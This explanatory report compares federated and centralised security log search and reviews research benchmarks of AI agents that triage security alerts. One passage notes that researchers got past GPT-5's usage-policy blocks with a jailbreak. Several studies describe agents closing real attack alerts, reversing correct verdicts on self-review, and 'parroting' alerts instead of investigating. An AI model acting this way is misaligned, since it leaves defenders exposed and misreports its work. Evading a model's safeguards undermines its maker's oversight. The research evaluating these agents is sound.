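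A federated platform sends a separate request to each tool and combines the answers. Say the company uses Okta to check passwords and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to store files. Okta keeps its log for 90 days, so the request for sign-ins succeeds, though a request for a longer period would return an error. The AWS event history also goes back 90 days but includes only management events, such as someone creating an access key. Reads of individual files are data events, so the 200 downloads from the finance folder would be missing unless the company had set up separate logging for them.

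Reading the history can also be slow. AWS accepts two lookups a second for each customer account and region, and returns at most 50 events per lookup. If a busy user generated 20,000 events in one region, the platform would need 400 lookups, which would take at least 200 seconds. The lookups must run in sequence because each page of results supplies the token for requesting the next. On the support forum AWS re:Post, a user pulling 90 days of events measured an average response time of 0.2 seconds in one region and about 4 seconds in another. At 4 seconds each, the 400 lookups would take nearly 27 minutes. The post is old and covers one user's experience, but it shows how much slower live queries can be than an indexed store.

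### What a second copy costs

Microsoft's list price for Sentinel's analytics tier, which runs detection rules, was $4.30 per gigabyte in the eastern United States on 20 October 2026. A company that commits to 100 GB a day pays $296 a day, or $8,880 for a 30-day month. These prices were reported by UnderDefense, which sells security services that run on Sentinel.

If the company has to keep a full year of logs, it must pay to store another 275 days, or 27,500 GB. Keeping these logs in the analytics tier costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month, or $2,750 a month in total. In Sentinel's data lake, Microsoft charges $0.026 per gigabyte a month and bills for only a sixth of the original size, so the same logs cost $119 a month.

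The company could also send everything straight to the lake, where it would pay $0.15 per gigabyte for ingestion and processing, plus storage:

| Where 100 GB a day goes | Monthly cost with a full year of logs |
|---|---|
| Analytics tier for the whole year | $11,630 |
| Analytics tier for 90 days, then the data lake | $8,999 |
| Data lake only | about $610, plus a charge for each search |
| Stays in the source tools | no Sentinel charge, but the federated platform has its own price |

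Federation could therefore save this company about $9,000 a month compared with the common arrangement in the second row, but only about $600 compared with the lake, which is also a central copy. So cost is a good reason to avoid expensive SIEM storage, but a much weaker reason to avoid centralising data.

The lake can't run detection rules, and Microsoft charges $0.005 for every gigabyte a query scans. One search through all 90 days in this example would scan 9,000 GB and cost $45.

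A company that moves to federated querying saves money only on the logs it stops sending to the SIEM, and it will probably keep sending some because its detection rules run there. Ray adds that an engineer can test a fixed rule on thirty days of history and get the same result each time, which is hard to do when an agent makes up its detection logic as it goes.

The saving is larger for sources that are too bulky to copy. Ray's examples are full recordings of network traffic, logs of every internet name lookup, and detailed cloud audit logs. Vega, which sells a federated product, puts the cost of moving data between clouds or regions at $0.08 to $0.15 per gigabyte in *Federated Security Analytics* (2026). At those rates, moving 10 terabytes a day would cost $292,000 to $548,000 a year, before storage and search. Federation makes such data searchable, but someone still has to record it and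 keep it at the source.

Companies also pay to centralise a lot of data they don't use. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which 42% of organisations put all their data into a SIEM with no plan to retrieve or analyse it. *Is log centralization dead?*, from the newsletter Equilibrium Security, makes a similar complaint and adds that it is hard to persuade a business to spend tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on logs "just in case". But nobody knows in advance which logs an investigation will need, so keeping logs that go unread isn't necessarily wasteful.

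### What the copy leaves out

Copying can also remove evidence. In *Beyond Collection*, Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) carried out 50 attacks that each let an intruder run commands remotely on a Linux system. They found 743 signs of attack in the raw data they recorded, then counted how many survived in the required fields of three common log formats. Splunk's format kept 63%, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) 58%, and Elastic's format 57%.

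The worst gap was in web traffic. In 27 of the 40 web attacks, the malicious code was in the body of the web request, which none of the formats requires, so the standardised logs didn't show the break-in itself. They often showed what followed, such as the intruder's programs starting.

These percentages make copying look worse than it has to be. A company can add optional fields, and many of the 743 signs, most of which a language model picked out, would prove little on their own. Federated products can lose the same details. Query, another federated vendor, converts search results to OCSF, so an agent that reads only the converted results might never see the missing fields. But the original record stays in the source tool, and the agent can retrieve the detail from there if the tool recorded it and hasn't yet deleted it.

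A live query also returns a system's current state, such as an account's permissions, while a central copy may be minutes or hours behind. Querying live avoids the delay from forwarding and indexing, but not the source's own logging delay.

Leaving data in place also avoids creating another database of every employee's sign-ins, messages and file names, which a thief could steal all at once. But the federated platform holds credentials for all the tools, which creates a different risk.

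### When the record has gone

Many intrusions last longer than the 90 days for which Okta keeps its records. Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by IBM and the Ponemon Institute that organisations take an average of 194 days to identify a breach. If an intruder first signed in 194 days ago, Okta deleted the record of that sign-in 104 days ago.

Ray's remedy is to keep a central archive in cheap storage and search it only occasionally. Okta offers automated exports for customers who need a longer history, and AWS lets them create a "trail" that keeps an ongoing record. An archive of sign-in and audit logs can be small. At 5 GB a day and Sentinel's lake prices, it would cost about $30 a month once it held a full year of logs. This largely answers the retention objection, provided the company starts the archive before it needs the logs.

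An archive also protects against tampering. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete the logs stored there, and a later federated query would find nothing. A copy already sent to storage that the intruder can't change would survive. The danger is smaller for a service like Okta, which keeps the log on its own systems. In either design, an intruder can prevent new records by switching logging off.

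Sources can also become unavailable during an incident, for example because a cloud service is down or the platform's credential has expired. A central store still has everything that arrived before the connection broke, while a federated query returns an error or, if the software handles the error badly, an empty list.

An empty search result can badly mislead an agent. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of organising an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts. With one common method, in which the agent chooses each search after reading the last result, the agent dismissed 98.6% of real attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something.

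These agents were searching a central SIEM, so federation didn't cause the failures. Alerts with few related records may also be harder to judge. But federation creates more ways to get an empty result, such as an expired record or a field name that the source doesn't use. The platform should report whether a tool found no matches or couldn't run the search, and which dates the search covered. For example, "no sign-ins since 12 March" is more useful evidence than "no sign-ins" because it gives the agent the period searched.

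### Translating at the last minute

Companies that centralise security data have to translate it into a common format first. According to Luo and colleagues, Google's security platform has about 1,000 active parsers, and the more than 200 updates they need each month take over 4,000 engineer-hours a year. Federation avoids some of this work, but a person or program still has to match different field names that refer to the same network address. The vendor Vega concedes in *A Brilliant Brain Without Eyes Is Still Blind* (2026) that inconsistent names can produce faulty joins and slightly wrong timelines. Mave connects to tools' APIs, which Vega warns weren't designed as permanent records.

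Defenders of federation propose translating at query time. Trellix, for example, advertises software that discovers field mappings automatically. Luo and colleagues have tested a related approach with their system, Sieve, which collects an example of each message format in a log and gives the examples to a language model with the analyst's question. The model then writes a short program that searches the full log.

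The researchers tested Sieve on 133 questions about five types of log and scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missing and wrongly included records and has a perfect score of 1. Sieve averaged 0.97 on simple searches and 0.91 on harder ones that involved counting, time windows or links between records. Scripts that the researchers wrote to imitate an analyst in a hurry averaged 0.66 on the harder questions. On a sample of 25 simple searches, Sieve scored 0.98, compared with nearly 1 for logs parsed beforehand.

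So translation at query time can work, at least within one log. The choice of model matters, because GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.76 on the harder questions. When it scored zero, its program ran without an error but returned the wrong records, so an analyst would have had no warning. The median query took 63 seconds, so six in a row, as in the Leeds investigation, would take just over six minutes.

Sieve also searches only one log at a time, and the 90-day question requires several. The central store's strongest technical advantage is joining records. It can match one account across five sources in a single query, while a federated platform has to fetch the records, work out which names refer to the same account and combine the records itself. Even Vega, in its comparison of the two designs, recommends centralising small volumes of data that need many joins.

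Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, tested OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases. The model tried each task twice and got about half the attempts right. These were general data tasks, and newer models would probably do better, but like a federated investigator, o3 had to find out how each database was organised before it could combine their data.

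### What changes when agents do the searching

The o3 model ran an average of 12.7 queries per attempt, and used more than half of them to find out which tables and columns existed and what they contained. When the researchers told it where to look, the average fell to 10.4. A security platform could give its agents similar notes about each tool. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) says most databases aren't built for this kind of exploration. Their designers expected either long analytical queries or frequent, predictable ones, but agents send many small queries that each touch different data.

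The rate limits matter most when many alerts arrive at once. Suppose a phishing campaign sets off 200 alerts within a few minutes, and the agent investigating each one needs ten pages of AWS events from the same customer account and region. At two lookups a second, the 2,000 lookups would take almost 17 minutes, even if no other software was using the same allowance. That is more than half the 29 minutes that CrowdStrike estimates intruders take, on average, to move to a second machine.

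Agents can avoid much of this by sharing results. Liu and colleagues had a model make 50 independent attempts at each of a set of database questions, and often less than 10% to 20% of the pieces of work were distinct. A platform could fetch the last hour of AWS events once and use them for all 200 investigations, though it would then be keeping a small, temporary central copy.

Having agents search a data lake instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the extra queries cost money. Microsoft charges the same rate for agents' queries as for people's. If agents run six queries for each of 100 alerts a day, and every query scans one full day of logs from the earlier example, the searches cost $300 a day, or $9,000 a month. That is slightly more than the analytics tier that the lake was supposed to replace. Most queries would read only part of a day's logs, so the real bill should be lower, but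 it would rise quickly if agents routinely searched 90 days.

Customers can limit the spending. Appel explains how to set up an email warning when lake queries approach a chosen volume, and the vendor Anvilogic (2026) offers daily budgets for AI use. Eilertsen and colleagues limited the time window and output of every database query in their experiment. Such limits can also hide evidence, since an agent allowed to search only the past day will miss a suspicious sign-in from two months ago.

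Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud, which sells a SIEM, doubts that agents will make federation practical for most companies. In *Log Centralization* (2023), he expected companies to keep centralising logs where they could and to add distributed searches where necessary. More recently, in *Decoupled SIEM*, he predicted "90% centralized / 10% federated". He argues that federated search is too messy for many customers and fails many compliance tests, and that an agent can't retrieve logs nobody saved. Ray would move much more of the searching to the source tools, but he also wants a central store for old records and large joins.

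Mave's customers may be able to combine the two designs. CybersecTools lists data platforms among the product's connections, so a company could presumably connect its archive. How far back the agents could look would then depend on when the company started saving its logs.

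## How well do AI agents investigate security alerts?

To investigate an alert, an agent has to search the right logs and read the results correctly. Nobody has published an independent test of how well Mave's agents do this, but researchers have tested comparable agents, mostly by giving an ordinary language model search tools and a simulated attack to investigate.

AI agents' results differ widely. GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in a test by Jajodia and colleagues. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising GPT-4.1's work, and with each one it closed at least 40% of the attack alerts as harmless. GPT-5 is the stronger model, but its task was also easier, because the researchers gave it the relevant slice of network traffic. GPT-4.1 had to find its own evidence, as Mave's agents do.

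### One alert and a searchable SIEM

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, the test closest to what Mave advertises. They took four days of recorded activity from a company network under a staged attack and replayed it through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent starts with a single alert. It can look up other alerts by rule, machine or time, search for a username or network address, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

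The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Many of the rest were as dull as a real queue, including 433 successful logins to a mail server. All five approaches used the same model and the same search tools:

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches in one pass, then decides | 91 (40%) |
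| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers its own checking questions | 158 (70%) |

(The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the paper's totals and scores.)

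Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, performed best and used the fewest tokens (words or parts of words). It used about 5,000 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used more than 33,000. Judging by its scores, Direct-Prompt raised only one or two false alarms. An analyst using it would see a short queue in which nearly every alert was a real attack, with no sign of the 91 attack alerts the agent had closed.

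However, missing an alert doesn't necessarily mean missing the attack. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and 220 of them came from the noisy stage when the attacker scans a web server for hidden directories and WordPress weaknesses. An analyst who received even a few of these would probably have noticed the scan. The miss rate is more worrying for a quiet intruder who sets off only one or two alerts, but the sample provides almost no evidence about such intrusions.

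### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues kept a transcript of all 6,235 investigations, so they could check what the agents had done before each mistake.

Empty search results were one reason agents wrongly closed attack alerts. ReAct was not the only approach that tended to do this after finding no records, as four of the five closed at least 88% of attack alerts in that situation. For harmless alerts, it made almost no difference whether the searches returned anything. The agents seem to have taken the lack of supporting evidence to mean that nothing had happened. But a single scanning request may leave no other trace, in which case the alert itself, which contains the suspicious web address, is the best evidence available.

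Of the 602 attack alerts that the five approaches wrongly closed, only 211 followed investigations that found no records. In the other 391, the agent found some records but still closed the alert. In some of those cases, empty results from other searches led the agent to do so. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

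Self-checking made decisions less accurate. Self-Refine reversed 95 of its decisions on review, 79 of which had been correct. Chain-of-Verification reversed 157, of which 132 had been correct. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks Chain-of-Verification caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 reversals without retrieving any new records.

The agents also investigated too little before closing an alert. An analyst will review an escalated alert, but perhaps nobody will review a closed one, so closing should require a more thorough search. ReAct instead averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

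Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, but only 32 were caught by all five. Every approach used GPT-4.1 with the same tools, so the model could reach most of the evidence, and whether it used that evidence depended on how the researchers had organised the work.

### A second agent to argue back

The researchers' remedy, AIDA, divides the work among four components. A Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict. An Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. An Adversary challenges the verdict. It can read the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't follow the same line of thought. Finally, a Judge either decides the case or sends the Strategist back for specific missing evidence.

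In one case, a user had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, which fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18% that belonged to the attack. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest of the five approaches.

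The argument between the agents contributed less to this result than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, but it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. When the researchers ran the Strategist alone on 300 of the alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. It raised five false alarms to the full system's one, but used less than a fifth of the tokens.

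Most of the improvement in catching attacks probably came from the Strategist's instructions. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision, require other searches when the first ones return little, and state that a lack of supporting records doesn't make an alert harmless. They also name scanning as a case where the alert may be the only evidence. That suits this sample, in which nearly all the attack alerts come from scanning. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning.

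A second scenario partly addresses this concern, though both scenarios come from the same family of test data. It included stolen data, cracked passwords and a web shell (a hidden page that lets an intruder run commands on a server). AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged two of the 317 harmless ones.

For buyers of Mave or any similar product, this means that two vendors could use the same model and tools, and one could still miss ten times as many attack alerts because of a page of instructions that the customer never sees.

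### Right verdict, no investigation

Suppose an agent receives the alert about the accountant in Leeds and reports that a sign-in from Singapore is unusual for this account, suggests stolen credentials and is therefore malicious. The verdict is correct, but everything in the report was already in the alert, and the agent hasn't found the fake invoice, the buyer's account or the 200 downloads. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this alert parroting in *SIR-Bench*. An agent that parrots alerts can still score well on verdicts if it has learned which kinds of alert usually turn out to be real.

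The researchers, who work at AWS, built their test from 129 patterns of past incidents in the company's response records. For each one, their software set up a similar cloud environment and carried out the attack from a separate account. A language model then varied details such as names, regions and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of the variations as unrealistic. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless.

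To detect parroting, engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation of each case should produce. They marked a finding as new if it wasn't in the alert and the agent would have to query a tool to discover it. In the Leeds case, "the account signed in from Singapore" would be an ordinary finding, while "a buyer's account signed in from the same network at 08:57" would be new. A program compares each expected finding with the claims in the agent's report and counts it as found if their ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, is high enough. A report that only repeats the alert can match the ordinary findings but gets no credit for the new ones. The program agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

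AWS's own agent, running on an unnamed model, recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly closed 73.4% of the harmless cases. But on the attack cases, it reported only 41.9% of the new findings that the engineers expected an investigator to discover.

The 41.9% figure may be too high. It equals the figure for the best of the four attack categories, and the other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%, so it can't be the average of all four. Weighting the categories by number of cases gives about 34%. The paper also reports that more cases had at least five new findings than had at least three, which is impossible. Its totals are therefore rough, but coverage is low in every category.

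Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly close 70–80% of harmless alerts, and they compare their agent with those figures. The estimates come from everyday operations, and the analysts did not investigate the same 794 cases as the agent, so the comparison can't establish that the agent is better.

Smaller tests show the same split between verdicts and investigation. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a test in which five models classified 35 cases from a laboratory network, three attacks and 32 harmless, and then explained the attacks. One model classified every case correctly but scored zero on lateral movement (the intruder's spread between machines) and found only two of the five methods the intruder had set up for getting back in. The only model that traced the lateral movement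 did so perfectly and found all five methods, but it also raised false alarms on seven harmless cases, the most of any model. Three attacks are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can get every verdict right and still investigate poorly.

Eilertsen and colleagues accidentally produced an even clearer example in the runs where their models couldn't search. Gemma 3 called all 100 harmless cases and all 100 attack cases benign, often with empty explanations. When it could search, it correctly closed only 52 of the harmless cases but recognised 81 of the attacks. A test that used only harmless alerts would therefore have ranked Gemma 3 higher without search than with it.

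### Following an incident to its source

Triage needs one decision per alert. A full investigation, which Mave also promises, needs a series of answers that depend on one another.

Jajodia and colleagues tested both jobs in SIABench. For triage, they gave the agent an alert and about 10,000 packets of surrounding network traffic. GPT-5 classified 132 of 135 alerts correctly, raising no false alarms and missing 3 of 55 attacks. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, classified 93 correctly and often mistook harmless traffic for an attack.

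To test full investigations, the researchers used 25 incidents, with 229 questions, from platforms that train junior analysts. The agent worked with evidence such as network recordings, copies of a computer's memory, phishing emails and malicious files, and it could run or install specialised tools to read it. The researchers also reworded questions that gave too much away. For example, they replaced "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" with a question about whether a scan had taken place.

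Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, but it answered every question in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 was close behind at 81% and completed five incidents. An agent can score this high and still complete few incidents because each has about nine questions. With an independent 82% chance on each question, it would complete only about one incident in six. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic will then fail every question about that document.

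The kinds of failure changed with newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the 11 models, ran out of turns on 63% of the questions, usually while repeating the same command. GPT-4o gave up on 26%, typically after four or five attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed far less often and rarely gave up. Most of their failures were wrong answers presented as findings, which are harder for an analyst to notice than an agent that has stopped.

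Using GPT-5 also triggered errors for violating OpenAI's usage policy, because studying malware can look like writing it. The researchers got round this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A commercial product would need a more dependable arrangement with the model's maker.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) measures the same chain of steps with a database. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, ran eight multi-stage attacks, including ransomware and business email fraud, against a fictional ski company with real security monitoring, and collected the logs in 57 tables. The agent has to work out for itself how the tables are organised. In a typical question, it starts from one alert and must find a detail connected with another, such as the ID of the account the attacker used next.

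A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last step before the correct one, 0.16 if it contains the step before that, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 over 589 questions, so it fully answered at most about six in ten. Scores correlated closely with how often a model's queries ran successfully, so a large part of the difficulty was searching an unfamiliar database.

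The researchers also removed the tables of alerts from other security tools, to imitate an attack that those tools had missed. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. Its score rose to 0.459 when it had the alerts without the raw logs. Part of this rise comes from the test's design, because the researchers generated the questions from the alert tables. But the drop without alerts suggests that agents rely on other tools' detections, which is a bad sign for the kind of threat hunting Mave's Warden does.

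Another 2025 benchmark, CyberSOCEval, covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes it as largely multiple-choice and says it doesn't require models to extract evidence from raw logs. Verdict reports a similar criticism from Microsoft. Both criticisms come from groups with their own benchmarks to promote. But picking the right answer from a list doesn't show that an agent could find it in a company's systems, so CyberSOCEval's scores would be weak evidence of how well a product like Mave's performs.

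### How old are these results?

Most of these tests used models that are well behind the best of late 2026:

| Test | Models | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models | AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts |
| Begimher and colleagues | One unnamed "frontier" model | 97.1% of attacks recognised |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 11, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 25 incidents completed |
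| Eilertsen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B | 100% of attack runs recognised |
| Wu and colleagues | 19, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 out of 1 |

Scores have risen quickly wherever researchers have repeated a test. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.293 and o3 scored 0.456. SC Media then reported 56.2% for GPT-5, and the 2026 version of the benchmark's paper added 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. No newer results have been published, but today's best models would very likely score higher, and the failures that Jajodia and colleagues saw most often in weak models, such as endless loops, may have almost disappeared.

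Results also depend on how long a model reasons. According to SC Media, GPT-5 scored 56.2% when it reasoned at length and 37.5% when it reasoned briefly, so limiting a model's reasoning can lower its score by more than switching to a newer model raises it. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B had an F1 score of 0.952, the same as GPT-4.1, while GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times larger than Qwen3.5 9B, scored 0.717. Size and general reputation are therefore poor guides, and a vendor has to test each model on the actual work. Microsoft (2025) says that its product teams use ExCyTIn-Bench to compare the performance and cost of different models for particular features.

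Mave hasn't named its models, so outsiders can't place it anywhere in the table.

### Analysts with an AI assistant

The benchmarks test agents working alone, but many companies will have analysts check an agent's work. Two controlled studies have measured how much an agent helps analysts, and the agent's maker was involved in each.

The larger study, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), tested Dropzone AI, whose agents do much the same job as Mave's. The alliance, a non-profit organisation with corporate members, randomly assigned 148 people with security experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either with Dropzone or with only the usual tools. One alert concerned unauthorised access to stored files in AWS, and the other a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying out stolen passwords. Dropzone is a member of the alliance and, according to the alliance's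 2025 press release, "supports the project" without any influence on the research. The release doesn't give the amount of support.

People with the AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The gain in accuracy is less clear, because the published figures differ. The Cloud Security Alliance reports gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy as 97% with AI and 86% without on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different measures, such as a detailed score and a simple count of correct conclusions, but neither source explains the difference.

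The speed result is the more convincing of the two because it is large and consistent. But the study covered only alerts that someone had already escalated as probably malicious, so it didn't test whether the AI helps people dismiss false alarms, which make up much of the work. Each person also investigated only two alerts, so the study couldn't test whether analysts stop checking the AI's work after months of seeing it be right.

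*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. Bono works for Microsoft. Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

Much of the first figure may come from the order of the queue, which Bono identifies as an important factor. Suppose 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 20. In random order, about two of those 20 will be malicious. If the agent moves all 10 to the front, the analyst finds five times as many without reading any faster. This helps when time is short, but the benefit shrinks if the analysts eventually read everything, and it depends on the agent not having put an attack near the end of the queue.

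Bono also found that analysts didn't simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But this finding doesn't cover the agent's harmless verdicts, which would be more dangerous to approve without checking because a real attack could be closed as harmless.

### How test cases differ from a real company

None of these benchmarks reproduces the setup Mave sells. ALERT-BENCH uses one SIEM, ExCyTIn-Bench one database, and SIABench a folder of files. SIR-Bench relies mainly on AWS's audit log, and its agent did worst on malicious programs because that log doesn't record what runs inside a server. No agent had to join records from an identity provider, an EDR product and a mail system made by three companies, each with its own names, limits and gaps. Jajodia and colleagues also assume all the evidence is intact and available,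 which federated querying can't guarantee.

The benchmarks also contain an unrealistically high share of attacks. Attacks make up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 41% of the triage cases in SIABench and 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench. In a real alert queue the share is usually tiny, so a false alarm rate that looks acceptable in a test can still mean that false alarms far outnumber real attacks.

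Test designers also prefer cases with one clear answer. Elastic describes a scripted scenario in which an apparently ordinary Bluetooth program loads a malicious file. Its researchers represent that file with the fingerprint of a harmless test file that every antivirus product deliberately flags. This is sensible, because the right answer never changes and nobody has to handle real malware. But when malware is new, only a few antivirus products may flag it, and the agent has to decide whether they are right.

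Public test cases can also leak into a model's training data. The incidents in SIABench came with published solutions, so the researchers disguised names and rewrote the descriptions. They also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. That is reassuring, although three of the four exercises were easy and the fourth had no difficulty rating.

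Knowledge of the company is the hardest thing to put in a benchmark. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months that researchers spent inside a large university's SOC, where they built an AI assistant with the analysts, most of whom were students. Triage there depended on formal procedures and on knowing the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. A burst of file copying at two in the morning might be theft or one department's regular backup, and the logs can look identical. Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. They suggest giving agents access to staff roles, maintenance schedules and change records, which would help if the company keeps them up to date.

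*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the methods have advanced faster than anyone has validated them in real operations. Commercial products are even less validated. Vectra AI, which sells one, says in *Agentic SOC explained* that no benchmark yet compares them. Until one does, a buyer's best substitute is to have the agent investigate a few of the buyer's own past incidents, including some that its analysts initially got wrong, and compare the agent's findings with what the company eventually learned.

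## What does it take to investigate every alert?

Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them come from real attacks, with one alert per attack. An AI agent investigates all 10,000 and decides which to pass on to the analysts. Because so few alerts come from real attacks, an agent that is rarely wrong can still give analysts mostly false alarms.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

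Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the agent passes on, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it passes on. If the agent has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it passes on 9.5 of the ten real alerts on an average day and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of passed-on alerts that are real, is then only about 9%.

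| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless alerts passed on per day | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Total for analysts | 109.4 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| Attacks missed | one every two days | one every two days |

As a rule of thumb, about half the alerts a sensitive agent flags are real when its false-positive rate equals the share of all alerts that are real, in this case one in 1,000.

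The 95% and 1% are close to AIDA's rates in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test, so about 95% of its escalations were real. With the same error rates in this company, about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about the software that raises alarms. The example was a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the staff to stop responding. An agent that investigates alerts has an easier job, because detection rules have already discarded most of the harmless records.

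Axelsson's prediction about staff has held up. Elastic found that analysts in its own SOC stopped reading the AI's summaries when the AI's verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the American retailer Target as a case where security products raised alerts that got lost in the noise.

### Checking everything, or only the top of the list

Without an agent, the analysts could rank the alerts by risk and examine only the riskiest. Suppose they have time for 110 a day, about as many as the agent would pass to them. Suppose they also recognise 90% of the real attacks they examine, the top of the range that Begimher and colleagues estimate for experienced analysts.

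With the agent, the analysts catch 90% of 9.5, or about 8.6 attacks a day. With the ranking, their total depends on how many real attacks are in the top 110. They catch 4.5 if five are there, and nine if all ten are, which is slightly more than with the agent. The analysts' own accuracy affects both totals equally, so investigating every alert catches more attacks whenever the agent's sensitivity is higher than the share of attacks that the ranking puts in the top 110.

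This assumes that the analysts stay equally careful and review every alert the agent passes on. If a hundred false alarms a day wear them down until they recognise only 45% of attacks, they catch 4.3 attacks, fewer than with the mediocre ranking. If they have time for only 50 of the agent's 109 alerts and take them in no particular order, they catch 3.9.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested both approaches in a simulation of a large technology company. A team that opened only the ten highest-ranked case files each day found 21% to 46% of the attacks, depending on how the software had combined the warning signs. In another experiment, a language model reviewed every alert from one detection system and closed those it judged harmless. It removed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system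 had detected. The share of all attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

So reviewing everything did worse than the best ranking. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different simulated periods and detection systems. The ranking experiment also contained about 36 attacks a day, which makes a limit of ten files unusually strict.

Canale got much better results by restricting which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. This version's detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and the model left at least one alert open for each of the other 25. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model closed 109 alerts that contained attack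 activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, the model closed every alert for four attacks.

The other 82 of the 209 attacks had already escaped the detection stage, so investigating every alert more carefully wouldn't have caught them. A vendor such as Mave can therefore truthfully claim to investigate 100% of alerts while its customer misses a large share of attacks.

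### What each investigation costs

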